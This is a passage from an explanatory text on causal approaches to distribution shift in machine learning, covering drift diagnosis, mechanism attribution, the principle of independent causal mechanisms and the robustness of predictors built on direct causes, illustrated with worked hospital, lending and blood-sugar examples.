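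Target drift did not change the marginal divergence. It could not have changed it in the first two graphs, because none of the inputs is an effect of the target. In the third graph, the result conflicts with Barboza and colleagues' corollary that P(X) may change when some inputs are effects of the target.

The change may have been too small to see. Suppose that, on the ward, 90% of patients who recover go home within a week, as do 10% of those who don't. When severe cases became resistant to the drug, overall recovery fell from 74.8% to 73.2%. Early discharges would then fall from 69.8% to 68.6%. In a window of 200 patients, chance alone moves that figure by about three points. Moving the prototypes at random may likewise have left the classes about as common as before. The flat line in the third graph comes from these simulations, and we can't assume that other targets with effects would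 produce one too.

Those effects also made the drift hard to detect from accuracy. In the third graph with linear equations, the tree lost little accuracy when the target's mechanism changed, because it could still predict the class from the target's effects. At example 8,000 of the structural-drift streams, the simulator removed the arrow from the target to one of these effects, X₇, and accuracy fell sharply. Barboza and colleagues cite this among cases where accuracy drops although both divergences may stay low. The true P(Y|X) must have changed, since X₇ no longer carried the same information about the class, so a low reading would again be an error in the estimate.

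Adding target drift to each of the other kinds of drift did not change how the marginal divergence behaved, but it reduced accuracy further. A rise in marginal divergence therefore does not rule out a change in the target's mechanism.

### Swapping one mechanism at a time

With the graph and data from both environments, an analyst can estimate how much each mechanism contributed to a change. Budhathoki and colleagues do this by building hybrids of the two environments. In the ward example, suppose the share of severe cases rises from 20% to 60% and recovery among treated severe cases falls from 50% to 40%, while doctors prescribe as before. Overall recovery drops by 19.2 points, from 74.8% to 55.6%.

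The analyst first estimates P(S), P(D|S) and P(R|S, D) in each environment. Next, the analyst replaces some of the old mechanisms with new ones, multiplies them together and computes the recovery rate that would result:

| Severity of admissions | Response to the drug | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 74.8% |
| New | Old | 60.4% |
| Old | New | 73.2% |
| New | New | 55.6% |

The contributions depend on the order of the swaps. If severity is swapped first, it accounts for 14.4 points and the drug for 4.8. If the drug is swapped first, it accounts for 1.6 points and severity for 17.6. Budhathoki and colleagues average the contributions over all orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. This attributes 16 points to severity, 3.2 to the drug and none to prescribing. An analyst who looked at each variable separately would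 have suspected a change in how doctors prescribe, because the share of patients on the drug rose from 32% to 56%.

*Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (Song, Mueller and Manatakis, 2026) compares these two approaches in simulations with 100 variables. Each simulation forced one, five or ten variables to new values, and the task was to identify which ones. COAST, which uses mechanism attribution, found 100%, 99% and 95% of them on average. Ranking variables by how far each had shifted found 60%, 40% and 24%. COAST also runs an optimisation over possible interventions, so its higher scores can't be credited to attribution alone. On data from melanoma cells, COAST ranked the right gene first in each of three cases where experimenters had disabled a single gene.

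The method needs the correct graph, as *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) states. Suppose only the share of severe cases rises, which lowers recovery by 14.4 points, and nobody recorded severity. An analyst using the graph D → R would attribute 12.3 points of the fall to the response to the drug and 2.1 to prescribing, although neither has changed.

A change in the outcome also differs from a change in a model's performance. A model that predicts recovery from severity and treatment still gives correct probabilities when severe cases become more common, so the 16 points above are no reason to retrain it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) therefore attributes the change in the model's performance to the mechanisms, again with Shapley values. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this kind of attribution requires a known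 graph and labelled data from both environments. It also separates changes in the population from changes in the software that computes the inputs, since both can alter the same input. Leest and colleagues give the example of a failed aggregation job that fills a column with empty values, which changes the mechanism from raw data to model input even though the patients are the same.

### Difference graphs

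Bystrova and Devijver look for the changed arrows directly, using a difference graph. This graph contains an arrow from one variable to another only if the direct effect differs between two environments. A missing arrow means the effect is the same in both, and that effect may well be strong. The graph shows weakened and deleted arrows in the same way, which avoids the problem of effects near zero.

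Comparing correlations would give wrong answers. Suppose X and Z are independent causes of Y, with Y = X + bZ + noise, and X, Z and the noise each have variance 1. If b rises from 1 to 3, the correlation between X and Y falls from 0.58 to 0.30, although X affects Y as before. The regression coefficient of Y on X stays at 1, so Bystrova and Devijver test whether coefficients are equal.

Whether a regression coefficient differs between environments also depends on which other variables are in the regression. In the chain X → Z → Y, suppose a hard intervention removes the arrow from Z to Y in one environment. If Y is regressed on X alone, the coefficient is zero in that environment and nonzero in the other, which might suggest that an arrow from X to Y has changed. If Z is included, the coefficient on X is zero in both. Bystrova and Devijver work out which sets of variables block all such misleading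 differences, and their algorithm uses equality tests to recover the arrows that changed.

They assume linear equations, no hidden common causes and a causal order that both environments share. The shared order rules out reversed arrows. An exogenous change, however large, adds no arrow to the difference graph.

### Counting shifts to find the graph

Often nobody knows the graph. Data from a single environment usually leave several candidates that fit equally well, but shifts between environments can help narrow them down. Perry and colleagues' Mechanism Shift Score computes each variable's distribution given its direct causes in a candidate graph, then counts the pairs of environments between which that distribution differs. The best candidate has the lowest total across all variables.

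The medical test from the previous section shows why this works. When the disease became more common, P(disease) changed but P(test | disease) did not, so the graph disease → test scores 1. The reversed graph scores 2 because P(test) and P(disease | test) both changed. If the test's specificity had also changed, both graphs would have scored 2, and the scores would not have distinguished them.

Perry and colleagues prove that no candidate can score lower than the true graph. They also prove that the probability that the true graph is the only minimum approaches 1 as environments accumulate, provided each mechanism sometimes shifts and sometimes doesn't. With six candidates and an even chance that any given mechanism differs between two environments, their bound puts this probability at no less than 66% for 20 environments and 98% for 40, assuming perfect tests for differences. They tried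 the score on measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows matched the accepted network, and the exceptions were ones whose direction researchers dispute.

The proof assumes that few mechanisms change at once, which Perry and colleagues call a hypothesis. It also assumes that the graph is the same in every environment. An arrow that exists in only some environments would count as a mechanism shift, so the score cannot show that the graph has changed.

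### What the data leave open, and what to repair

Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that different signatures do not identify the mechanism behind a drift. Identifying it would require assumptions, such as no hidden common causes, that they say real settings hardly satisfy. An experiment can sometimes distinguish a sicker population from a weaker drug when records cannot. On the ward, a randomised trial would show that the drug's average benefit had risen if severe cases had become more common, but had fallen from 12 points to 10 if those cases had become resistant.

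The diagnosis matters because the repairs differ. *CausalShift* (2026), a preprint without peer review, proposes software that reweights the training data when the inputs have shifted and retrains the model when P(Y|X) has. For uncertain cases it offers conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers with a chosen error rate, although the weighted version it describes has its guarantee under covariate shift. The causal distinctions allow a finer division:

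| Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|
| A root variable changed, and the model uses all the target's direct causes and none of its effects | Keep the model; reweight or refit if it is too simple |
| A mechanism other than the target's changed, and the model lacks a direct cause of the target | Add the missing cause, or refit on new data |
| The target's mechanism changed | Collect new labels and retrain |
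| The target gained a direct cause | Record that cause, collect new labels and retrain |
| The target no longer affects one of the inputs | Drop that input and its effects, and refit on the old data |
| The data pipeline failed | Repair the pipeline and keep the model |

The fifth repair would have worked in the third simulated graph. Without X₇ and the variable it affects, the remaining inputs relate to the target as they did before, so the old labels are still usable.

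Discarding a model whenever a detector signals drift can hurt accuracy. Barboza and colleagues paired their decision tree with a standard drift detector, and under endogenous drift with nonlinear equations the detector seemed to worsen the immediate loss of accuracy. They suggest that some drifts only move the data into a region the model has not yet been trained on, so it needs more examples there but can keep what it has already learned.

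Keeping old mechanisms too long can also reduce accuracy. In a test on electricity prices, Barboza and colleagues learned a graph and its mechanisms from the first half of the data and used them to generate synthetic training examples. When labels arrived 100 examples late, adding 100 synthetic examples raised one learner's accuracy over the next 100 predictions from 71.8% to 80.8%. Adding 10,000 lowered it to 61.0%, probably because the synthetic examples reflected a market that had since changed.

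## Why mechanisms are expected to stay the same

The definition of a causal graph does not require its mechanisms to stay the same from one environment to the next. Researchers who expect this rely on a further claim, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf and colleagues state it as the claim that the process generating the data consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". The argument from this principle to stable predictions has four premises:

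- Separate mechanisms, one for each variable, together produce the joint distribution.
- One mechanism can change while the others stay as they are, a property that researchers call autonomy or modularity.
- A mechanism carries no information about the distribution of its inputs.
- Most shifts change only a few mechanisms.

If all four hold, and the target's mechanism is not one of the few that changed, a model that uses all the target's direct causes still gives correct probabilities. This guarantee is covered in the next section.

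### Autonomy in economics

The idea is older than machine learning. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined measuring how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the throttle. The curve could be very accurate and help a driver hold a chosen speed, but it would fail as soon as some part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo considered a relation more autonomous the more changes elsewhere it survives.

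Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from his teacher, Ragnar Frisch. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) cites the preface to a 1948 text by Frisch and others, which says the "most basic question one can ask about a relation" is "How autonomous is it?" He also mentions a criterion that the historian of economics Kevin Hoover attributes to Herbert Simon, by which the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

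Pearl built autonomy into causal models in general. Autonomy allows do(D := 1) to replace one equation in the ward example and keep the rest. He also expected methods for discovering causal graphs to work best on data from slightly varying conditions, where "accidental independencies are destroyed and only structural independencies are preserved". Schölkopf sees his group's contribution as combining these older ideas with the claim about information.

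### One mechanism for each variable

Any joint distribution of severity, drug and recovery can be factorised as P(S) P(D|S) P(R|S, D), so the factorisation alone isn't evidence that the ward contains three separate processes. The further assumption is that each factor describes a separate process in the ward: people fall ill, doctors prescribe, and patients' bodies respond. If so, any change in the joint distribution must come from a change in at least one of these processes.

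The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright objects that many systems have mechanisms that cannot be changed separately. One of her examples, in *Causation: One Word, Many Things* (2004), is the carburettor, which mixes fuel with air in older car engines. Several causal relations inside it depend on the shape of the same chamber, because engineers save space and material by using one piece of metal for several purposes. Reshaping the chamber to alter one of these relations therefore alters others.

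A modeller can reply by adding the shape of the chamber to the graph, with an arrow to each quantity it affects. A new shape is then an exogenous change that leaves every equation the same. Similarly, on the ward, a shortage of nurses might mean that fewer patients get the drug and that all patients recover more slowly, which looks like two mechanism changes. If the graph includes staffing levels, the shortage is a single change in a root variable. But the modeller has to think of including staffing, and the records have to cover days with many nurses and days with few.

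### When people respond to the change

Autonomy is often plausible for physical and biological processes. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages before using them to make proteins. Genomes differ between species, but evolution has probably changed the basic splicing machinery little, so a causal model of splicing might carry over from one species to another.

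However, people can notice that one mechanism has changed and adjust their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists had estimated how households and firms behaved under past policies and used the results to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas argued that the estimates described decision rules suited to the old policies, and that people would choose different rules under the new ones.

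Consumption is one of the areas Lucas discussed. Suppose a government has only ever made one-off tax cuts, and households have spent 30p of each extra pound and saved the rest. An economist who treats spending given income as a stable mechanism predicts that a permanent cut worth £100 a year will raise yearly spending by £30. But households that expect the money every year may spend £90. The government changed only its rule for taxes, and the households' rule for spending changed as a result.

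Many economists responded by modelling deeper mechanisms, such as people's preferences, and deriving the decision rules from them. In the example, expected future income becomes a second direct cause of spending. The tax policy changes what households expect, but the way spending depends on current and expected income can stay the same. However, nobody observes expectations or preferences directly, and preferences may also change.

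A predictive model can itself provoke such a response. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) study this in *Performative Prediction*. One case is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that the default rate in some group of borrowers is

default rate = 7% + 0.6 × interest rate

and that the bank used to charge everyone 5%, so that 10% defaulted. It then trains a model on these data and sets the interest rate at the predicted default rate plus 2 points. The model predicts 10%, the bank charges 12%, and 14.2% default. After retraining, the bank charges 16.2% and 16.7% default. The figures settle at a default rate of 20.5%, where the model's prediction is correct, but only because the bank acts on it. They settle because each extra point of predicted risk adds only 0.6 points of real risk.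 Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way under certain conditions, including that the data respond weakly enough to the model.

The equation for defaults never changed in this example, so modellers could in principle have predicted defaults correctly throughout by including the omitted cause, the interest rate. But they could not have estimated its effect from the original data, because every borrower had paid 5%.

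Strategic classification concerns people who change their own data to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) treats it as a game in which an institution announces a classifier and people then alter their features, which takes money or effort. Suppose half of all borrowers are careful. Of the careful borrowers, 95% repay and 80% have a savings account, while of the others, 75% repay and 20% have an account. Among all account holders, 91% repay. If the bank announces that it favours account holders, everyone may open an account, and the repayment rate among account holders would then fall to 85%.

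Opening an account did not make anybody more or less likely to repay. The announcement changed the mechanism behind one of the inputs but not the mechanism behind the target. This kind of gaming is therefore a reason to use direct causes as inputs. If borrowers tried to please the bank by paying off other debts, and lower debt makes default less likely, a model that had learned this effect correctly would still estimate their risk of default correctly.

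### Information about the inputs

The premise about information is that knowing how common each value of a cause is should not help anyone work out how the cause produces its effect. Unlike autonomy, which is about what happens when something changes, this premise also applies when nothing changes.

Schölkopf explains this with an example from vision. People can usually infer an object's shape from what they see because the shape does not depend on where they stand. The Beuchet chair, an optical illusion, is an exception, because its two separate objects look like one chair from a carefully chosen spot. A virtual-reality headset violates this independence more thoroughly, since it adjusts the scene to the position of the viewer's head.

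The premise does not hold in reverse, from effect to cause. Suppose that X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that its effect is Y = X². Nothing about the function can be inferred from the distribution of X. But the values of Y are concentrated near 0, with a tenth of them below 0.01. Predicting X from Y requires the inverse function, X = √Y, which is steepest where the values of Y are densest. Because X is evenly spread, the density of Y equals the slope of the inverse, 1/(2√Y). Anyone who knew that X was evenly spread and that Y rose with X could therefore recover the inverse from values of Y alone. Schölkopf shows more generally that if the density of the cause is unrelated to the slope of the function, the density of the effect is related to the slope of the inverse, except in the trivial case Y = X.

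The premise is doubtful wherever somebody chose the causes with the effect in mind. On the ward, for example, doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases, presumably because they knew it helped those patients most. An outsider who saw only the prescriptions could then guess fairly well how patients responded to the drug. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar problem in question-and-answer data. In a classroom, a teacher may adapt the question to what the student knows.

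There is also a version of the premise that uses ordinary statistical independence. Suppose we have data from many hospitals. Each has its own parameter θ for the distribution of a two-valued cause X, such as severity, and its own parameter ψ for the response of a two-valued effect Y, such as recovery. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, restate a theorem of Guo and colleagues for data in which the order of patients within a hospital carries no information. Such data fit a model with independent θ and ψ exactly when

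(Y₁, …, Yₙ) is independent of Xₙ₊₁ given (X₁, …, Xₙ), for every n.

In other words, once we know how ill the first n patients were, their recoveries do not help us predict how ill the next one will be. Specialist hospitals would violate this condition. They attract severe cases because they treat them well, so a run of surprisingly good recoveries suggests a specialist hospital, where the next patient is more likely to be a severe case. Recording which hospitals are specialist centres might restore the independence within each type of hospital.

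### The evidence from unlabelled data

The premise that the distribution of the causes contains no information about the mechanism leads to a prediction that researchers can check without waiting for a shift. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, for which only the inputs are known. The unlabelled examples improve the estimate of P(X), which can improve the estimate of P(Y|X) only if the two are related. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore predicted that unlabelled data should not help when the inputs cause the target. Unlabelled data may help when some inputs are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it.

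For example, suppose healthy people have temperatures around 37°C and people with a certain infection have temperatures around 39°C. Thousands of readings without diagnoses would show two clusters with a gap near 38°C, and a handful of diagnosed patients would be enough to tell which cluster is which. But thousands of records of the doses patients received would not reveal the dose at which a drug starts to work.

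Schölkopf and colleagues ran no new experiments. They sorted the datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction and compared the published results:

| Earlier study | Datasets | Inputs cause the target | Some inputs are effects or share a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 11 methods (2006) | 8 | 1 dataset, no significant gain | Gains in most |
| Self-training with six classifiers (2010) | 26 | 3 datasets, no significant gain | Gains in several |
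| Regression (2006) | 31 | 9 datasets, usually little gain | 7 datasets, gains in all |

The results agree with the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. Only 13 datasets in the three studies counted as causal. The researchers who made the prediction also classified the datasets, a process they call subjective, and 15 of the 31 regression datasets fit neither category. In the benchmark study, the methods could use the test inputs, which might have helped regardless of causal direction.

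They tested whether unlabelled data reduced the error on the regression datasets. The p-value was 0.0156 for the seven anticausal datasets and 0.6523 for the nine causal ones. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest value this two-sided test can produce, and it occurs when all seven change in the same direction. The value of 0.6523 means the test found no gain, but it doesn't show that there was none. They report no direct test of whether the two groups differed.

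Theory also limits what such results can show. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe how Matthias Seeger reached the same negative conclusion in 2000 without mentioning causes. If the parameters of P(X) and P(Y|X) are independent in a Bayesian model, unlabelled data don't change beliefs about P(Y|X). Causality matters only for the further claim that real parameters are independent when X causes Y and usually not when Y causes X.

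Mey and Loog add that unlabelled data can reduce a model's error even when P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X), because the average error depends on which inputs occur. For example, unlabelled doses could help choose the best straight line for the curve Y = X² in an earlier section. A gain on a causal dataset would therefore not refute the premise. The lack of a gain on an anticausal dataset would not refute it either, because unlabelled data is not guaranteed to help in that direction.

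### Later tests on language

Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more results, all from language processing. They classified tasks by which text or label came first. Summarising an article is causal, because somebody wrote the summary after reading the article. Judging a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, because the opinion led to the text. For some tasks, the classification depends on how the data was created. Question answering is anticausal if annotators pick a passage and then write a question that it answers, but causal if they start with a search query and look for the answer.

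Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 points across 55 published results on causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 on anticausal tasks, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). This is better evidence than the earlier meta-analysis because it compares the two groups directly. But the causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so they included large gains and losses even though their average was close to zero. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias may have affected the published results, and that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others.

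They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They enciphered English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, then corrupted either the original or the enciphered text, whichever was to be the effect. Unlabelled data raised the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the two causal cases and by 38 points in both anticausal cases. The design may explain some of this gap, because the models learned from unlabelled text by restoring corrupted sentences, and only the anticausal models had corrupted text as their input.

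Another of their tests looked for the asymmetry itself. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that describes a distribution. If the distribution of a cause C and the mechanism that produces its effect E share no information, then, up to a constant,

K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C|E))

No algorithm can compute K, so Jin and colleagues measured how far neural networks could compress six sets of translations whose original language they knew. Describing the original first took less space in five of the six. For English texts translated into Spanish, that order took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse. If direction made no difference, there would still be an 11% chance of at least five of the six sets coming out this way. In both English–French sets, describing the English text first took less space, whichever language was the original, so for that pair the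 languages themselves may matter more than the causal direction.

Jin and colleagues also compared how much models gained from adapting to a new environment with a few labelled examples. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal results and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones, as they had predicted from the stability of mechanisms. The link is not obvious, because if P(Y|X) were the same in both environments, a flexible model with enough data would gain little from adapting.

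Other work goes beyond the division into causal and anticausal tasks. von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, consider a disease that doctors predict from both risk factors and symptoms. They argue that the useful information is in the distribution of symptoms given risk factors, rather than in the distribution of all inputs together. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the approach to other causal graphs by generating synthetic labelled examples from a learned causal model. They report that the method worked on simulated and real data, but say the reason unlabelled data help is still not fully understood.

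### How many mechanisms change at once

Schölkopf and colleagues call the last premise the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They wrote in 2021 that small changes in a distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously" when those factors are the causal mechanisms. They present the hypothesis as consistent with independent mechanisms, but independence alone does not make changes rare.

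Suppose a system has ten mechanisms and each independently has an even chance of changing in a shift. All ten change in only about one shift in a thousand, but five change on average, and the target's mechanism changes half the time. The formal version of sparsity that Perry and colleagues use requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. This can be enough to learn about the graph but not for prediction, which depends on whether the target's mechanism has changed. Perry and colleagues also concede that sparsity is hard to verify.

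In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright objects that causal regularities hold only where a stable arrangement of parts produces them and little interferes from outside. Moving to a new place may change much of that arrangement at once. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) cite her to support the view that causal regularities are often narrower in scope than people assume. They add that social scientists generally see no reason to think causal relations are universal. Their example is that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

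The Tennessee result came from a 1980s experiment that randomly assigned pupils to classes. California reduced class sizes across the state from 1996, and its schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers for the extra classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smaller class raises a pupil's test score by 5 points and an inexperienced teacher lowers it by 6. In an experiment that leaves the mix of teachers unchanged, the average score rises by 5 points. In a programme that raises the share of inexperienced teachers from 10% to 60%, the average rises by only 2 points, because the change in teachers lowers it by 3.

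On this account, scores depend on class size and teachers in the same way in both states, and the regularity looked narrow because it left out the teachers. Other conditions may also matter, such as the curriculum, available space or what the pupils' parents do. Cartwright's objection still applies if the list of such conditions is long and differs from place to place.

### Whether the claim can still be tested

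The replies to Cartwright, to Lucas and to the work on performative prediction all let a modeller add a variable after a relation has failed. If there is no limit on such additions, no failure can count against the claim that mechanisms stay the same, because the modeller can always say that some unrecorded condition changed. Similarly, a graph with arrows from the environment to every variable fits any set of environments.

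The claim that *some* description of a system has stable mechanisms is therefore closer to a research strategy than to a hypothesis. A claim about a particular list of causes can be tested if the modeller fixes the list before seeing the new data. Suppose the modeller adds teacher experience to the class-size model after seeing the results from California. The revised model predicts that scores will improve by 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 points under a programme in another state that raises the share of inexperienced teachers from 10% to 30%. If the gain is only 1 point, and chance and poor measurement can't explain the difference, the revised mechanism is also wrong, at least in that state.

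Explanations based on preferences are harder to test because economists infer preferences from the behaviour they want to explain. They become testable when one set of preferences has to account for behaviour under several policies. In the tax example, an economist could estimate preferences from one-off cuts and from cuts that households knew would last five years, then predict the response to a permanent cut. If each policy required a different set of preferences, preferences would be no more stable a mechanism than the spending rule they replaced.

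Such tests need outcomes from the new environment, which users seldom have when they must decide whether to trust a model. They can look at how the mechanism behaved in earlier environments, but they learn only about the kinds of change that occurred there. Haavelmo's throttle curve would have passed any number of tests on flat, dry roads with a car in good repair, but those tests would not have shown whether it held on a hill.

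## What a model built on direct causes is guaranteed and what it gives up

A causal predictor uses only the target's direct causes. If the target's mechanism stays the same in a new environment, the probabilities the predictor learned are still correct, and if the other inputs can shift strongly enough, no other model has a smaller worst-case error. Both advantages depend on strict conditions, and when shifts are mild, a causal predictor can be much less accurate than other models.

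### Why P(Y | direct causes) stays the same

Let C be all the direct causes of the target Y, and let Y := f(C, U), where the noise U is independent of C. Suppose someone intervenes on other variables without changing this equation.

1. Among cases in which the direct causes have the values c, the target equals f(c, U).
2. Because U is independent of C, it has the same distribution among these cases as among all cases. Therefore P(Y ≤ y | C = c) = P(f(c, U) ≤ y).
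3. The right-hand side depends only on the function f and the distribution of U. The intervention changes neither.
4. U is still independent of C afterwards. The direct causes depend on their own noise and on the noise of variables further upstream. The graph has no loops, so U is not part of that noise.

The distribution of Y given its direct causes is therefore the same before and after the intervention. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the result to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove it for linear models under both hard and soft interventions. They add that an intervention may also change the arrows among the other variables, as long as Y responds to its direct causes as before.

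Peters and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for indirect causes or for an incomplete set of direct ones. On the ward, for example, a model that used severity but not treatment predicted poorly when doctors changed whom they treated.

A model's average error can change even when its predicted probabilities stay correct. If a patient's true chance of recovery is p and the model predicts p, the expected squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise) is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For the model that predicts recovery on the ward from both severity and treatment, the average squared error rose from 0.165 to 0.204 when severe cases rose from 20% to 60% of patients. The new mix of patients was simply harder to predict, because it included many more treated severe cases, whose chance of recovery was 50%.

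### Predicting from a cause and an effect

A small example with invented numbers shows both what a causal predictor protects against and what it costs. A clinic wants to predict a patient's blood sugar an hour after a meal (Y). It knows how much sugar the meal contained (X₁), and it has a reading from a cheap sensor on the patient's arm (X₂). All three are deviations from their averages. X₁ has variance 1, and

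Y := X₁ + U, where U has variance 1

X₂ := Y + W, where W has variance 0.25

The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂, so the meal is a cause of the target and the reading is an effect of it. The best linear model weights each source by the inverse of its noise variance. The sensor has a quarter of the noise variance and gets four times the weight, so this two-input model is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. The causal predictor is X₁ alone. The table gives the average squared error of each model without retraining.

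| Change | Two-input model | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 |
| Meals vary more in sugar | 0.2 | 1 |
| The sensor's noise variance becomes v | 0.04 + 0.64v | 1 |
| A fault files readings under the wrong patients | 3.08 | 1 |
| A drug stops the meal from affecting blood sugar | 0.24 | 2 |

Without any change, the two-input model's prediction error is Y − 0.2X₁ − 0.8X₂. Substituting the equations for Y and X₂ reduces this to 0.2U − 0.8W, so the mean squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. The causal predictor's prediction error is U, which has variance 1, so its mean squared error is 1.

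Neither expression contains X₁, so neither error changes when meals become more varied. A model that used only the sensor would be affected. Its best coefficient is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, or 2/2.25 = 0.889. If the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4, the best coefficient becomes 5/5.25 = 0.952, because a high reading is now more likely to mean high blood sugar and less likely to be noise. Keeping the old coefficient gives an error of 0.259, slightly more than the 0.238 from the new one.

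Sensors wear out, which raises the variance of W. The two-input model's error rises to 1, matching the causal predictor's, only when v = 1.5, six times the training value. Below that value, the two-input model has a lower error than the causal predictor, even though it was fitted to data from a better sensor.

The filing fault does more harm. Each patient now has another patient's reading, so X₂ keeps its variance of 2.25 but is unrelated to the patient's own blood sugar. The two-input model misses by 0.8X₁ + U − 0.8X₂, and since these terms are unrelated, its error is 0.64 + 1 + 1.44 = 3.08. Always predicting the average would give an error of only 2.

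In the last row, Y := U, so the meal no longer affects blood sugar. The causal predictor still predicts higher blood sugar after sugary meals. It misses by U − X₁, which gives an error of 2, compared with 1 for always predicting the average. The two-input model's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.24, because it puts little weight on the meal and its sensor measures blood sugar whatever the cause.

### The smallest worst-case error

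Suppose the clinic has no idea which change to expect, except that none will affect how blood sugar responds to meals. It could choose the model g whose largest error over all the environments it considers possible is as small as it can be:

minimise over g: the maximum over environments e of E[(Yᵉ − g(Xᵉ))²]

Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, considered linear models and interventions of any strength on all the variables except the target. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) reports his statement that the causal predictor is then the only solution, and extends the result to nonlinear functions with a short proof.

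Write the target as Y = f(X) + U, where f depends only on the direct causes and U averages zero. If an intervention forces all the inputs to the values a, the error of a model g is

(f(a) − g(a))² + Var(U)

For the causal predictor, g = f, so its error is Var(U) for every a. Any other model differs from f for at least one a, and its error is larger there, so its worst-case error is larger too. The same steps apply when the inputs include an effect of the target, because a sensor forced to show a certain value no longer responds to blood sugar.

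There is no limit to how much worse a linear model can do when it also uses the sensor. If the meal is average and the sensor shows 5, the two-input model predicts 4 when the true mean is 0, so its error is 17. If the sensor shows 50, its error is 1,601. Such readings may never occur, and guarding against them has a drawback. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) make a similar criticism of related methods that guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Those distributions may include impossible values, such as negative ages, and the resulting evaluations can be too pessimistic.

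Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that one suitable environment is enough for the causal predictor to have the smallest worst-case error, even without extreme shifts. The filing fault is such an environment. When the readings come from the wrong patients, only the meal carries information about blood sugar, so no model can get an error below 1. Every model therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1 on any list of environments that includes the fault. The causal predictor's error is exactly 1 in every environment, so no model can have a smaller worst-case error.

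Other models may match the causal predictor's worst-case error, however. Suppose that instead of mixing up readings, the broken sensor always shows 0. The model X₁ + 0.44X₂ has an error of 1 when the sensor is broken, the same as the causal predictor, but only 0.56 when the sensor works. If these are the only two possibilities, both models have the smallest possible worst-case error, and the causal predictor is the poorer choice. Christiansen and colleagues show that in linear models, the causal predictor is the only one with the smallest possible worst-case error if the inputs can vary without limit in every direction.

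### When a direct cause is missing

Exercise lowers blood sugar. If the clinic does not record exercise, its effect is part of U. Suppose the clinic starts treating bedridden patients, whose blood sugar after the same meal is 3 units higher than that of earlier patients. The causal predictor now misses by U + 3, so its error rises from 1 to 10. The two-input model misses by 0.2(U + 3) − 0.8W, and its error rises only from 0.2 to 0.56, because the sensor picks up the effect of the missing exercise.

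In the complete graph, this change is exogenous and leaves every mechanism the same. A causal predictor with both meals and exercise as inputs would still have worked. A model with only some of the direct causes is not protected from such a change, and real datasets often lack some of them, as a later section describes.

A model can use the direct causes even when the data record only combinations of them. Suppose a target depends on Z₁ + 2Z₂, but an instrument records only the sum A = Z₁ + Z₂ and the difference B = Z₁ − Z₂. Since Z₁ + 2Z₂ = 1.5A − 0.5B, a model can make the same predictions from A and B. Bing and colleagues show that this works for any transformation of the causes that loses no information and is the same in every environment. Changing the instrument between environments would break the second requirement. They also show that solving the worst-case problem does not identify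 the causes, because many different reconstructions of them give the same predictions.

### When a hidden variable affects both cause and target

Suppose stress makes people eat more sugar and also raises their blood sugar directly. Let it contribute half the variance of X₁ and half the variance of U, so their covariance is 0.5. The best fit to the training data from meals alone is now 1.5X₁, with an error of 0.75. The coefficient overstates the meal's effect because people who ate a lot were often also under stress. A randomised trial of diets would show that the causal function is still X₁, which has an error of 1 in the training data.

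The fitted model misses by U − 0.5X₁. Its error is therefore

1 + 0.25 Var(X₁) − Cov(X₁, U)

and depends on how people come to eat what they eat. In the table, the variance of X₁ is always 1.

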